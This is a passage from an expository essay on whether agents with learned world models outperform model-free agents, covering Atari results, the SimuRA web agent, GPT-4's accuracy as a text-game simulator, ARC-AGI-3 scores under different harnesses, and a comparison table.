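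Another cause is that the ball in Pong occupies very few pixels, so a model can predict the screen almost perfectly and still get the ball wrong. Lu and colleagues gave errors around the ball extra weight during training. In a separate test, with every model trained on the same records, this raised the scores of new policies by 6 to 12 points for four of the five types of model. None came close to 21, and the score with STORM's model stayed at −21, mainly because the model often failed to respond to the player's actions.

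These results limit what the Atari contests can show about Holland's third option, because an agent whose model predicts untried actions badly can still win if it can keep testing its policy in the real game.

### Simulating web pages with a language model

Language models allow a different comparison, because one network can propose actions, predict their results and judge the predictions. *SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses this approach to operate websites. The agent first summarises the current page in words. A policy module proposes several actions, a world model describes the page that would probably follow each one, and a critic judges how far each predicted page would advance the user's goal. The agent then takes the action the critic rates highest. Working in words leaves out irrelevant details, such as the position of every advertisement. All these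 modules use language models already trained on large amounts of text, so nobody had to train a simulator of the web.

SimuRA completed 32.2 per cent of a set of flight searches on real websites, while an earlier browsing agent completed none. The two agents also differed in ways other than simulation, so this comparison doesn't show how much simulation helped. Deng and colleagues also compared SimuRA with a version that planned by ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead, and found that simulation improved the success rate by up to 124 per cent. If that maximum applies to the flight searches, the version without simulation completed about 14 per cent of them.

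Both versions in this comparison use the same kind of pretrained language model, so they have the same prior data. But the simulating version uses more computing, because for every decision it has to propose several actions, describe their results and judge the descriptions. A stricter test would let the other version use the same amount of computing, for example to write several plans and choose the best one without describing what each would do. If the simulating version still did better, its advantage would come from the predictions rather than the extra computing.

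The agent's success also doesn't show how accurate its predictions are. Wang, Todd and colleagues measured accuracy in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) by asking GPT-4 to predict how the state of simple text games would change after each action. When something significant changed, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9 per cent of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, a ten-step rollout would be entirely correct less than 1 per cent of the time.

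GPT-4 is now an old model, so the figure is weak evidence of what current models can do. An agent with inaccurate predictions can still choose well if the mistakes don't affect its choice, and it can limit its mistakes by looking at the real page after each action.

### ARC-AGI-3

Atari agents practise the same games they are tested on, and flight-booking sites resemble many pages that language models have read about. To test an agent for Holland's "occasionally novel" world, researchers need tasks in which it doesn't know what to expect. The closest existing test is probably ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then win. People can solve all of the games.

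The best score by a leading AI model at the release was 0.50 per cent, according to the Foundation's April rescoring. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, as well as on winning, so 0.50 per cent doesn't mean that the model won one game in 200. An agent that tries everything until something works will score badly even if it eventually wins.

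The 62.7 per cent comes from the Foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a language model to a game. It passes the screen's contents to the model, carries out the model's chosen actions and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still access. The Standard harness treats models from every company alike. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another of the Foundation's harnesses, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text and images it can access at one time.

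The language model was the same in both tests, so the difference of 37 percentage points came from the harness. This is plausible because a player who forgets what a button did has to press it again. The score on the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the higher score is a better guide to what the complete system can do. A higher score on a different harness does not show that the model has improved.

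These scores show that an artificial agent can learn to act well in games it has never seen, with few wasted actions, but not whether it formed a model of each game. It may have worked out the rules and planned with them. Or it may have recognised similarities to games in its training data, or learned which actions worked without being able to predict the others. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by stopping a game and asking the agent to predict the result of an action it hasn't taken, or by giving it a new goal under the same rules. An agent that had learned the rules should be able to do both without further practice.

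There is also no matching agent without a world model. To learn whether prediction contributed to the score, researchers would have to give the same language model the same harness and computing budget, but prevent it from predicting results before it acts. That is difficult because a language model can predict results internally without writing them down.

### Results side by side

Agents with a learned model do better in most of the comparisons, but their advantage is clearest where nobody has tuned a model-free method for the task, or where the agent with the model also uses more computation.

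| Comparison | Held equal | Different | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero and BBF, Atari | Experience | BBF used less computing and had more runs | Neither |
| EfficientZero V2 and BBF, Atari | Experience | Size of network, updates per action | Model, by a modest margin |
| DreamerV3 and general Q-learning methods, Atari | Experience | DreamerV3's scores came from its own designers | Model |
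| DreamerV3 and SAC, robots with known positions | Experience | Computing, tuning | No model, slightly |
| DreamerV3 and specialised methods, robots with cameras | Experience | Computing, tuning | Model |
| Wayfarer and DreamerV3, ten hard Atari games | Number of frames | Copies of the game played at once, number of runs | Neither |
| SimuRA with and without simulation | Tasks, prior data | Simulation used more computing | Model |
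| GPT-6 Astra and people, ARC-AGI-3 | The games | Prior data, harness | Can't tell, since no matching agent lacked a model |
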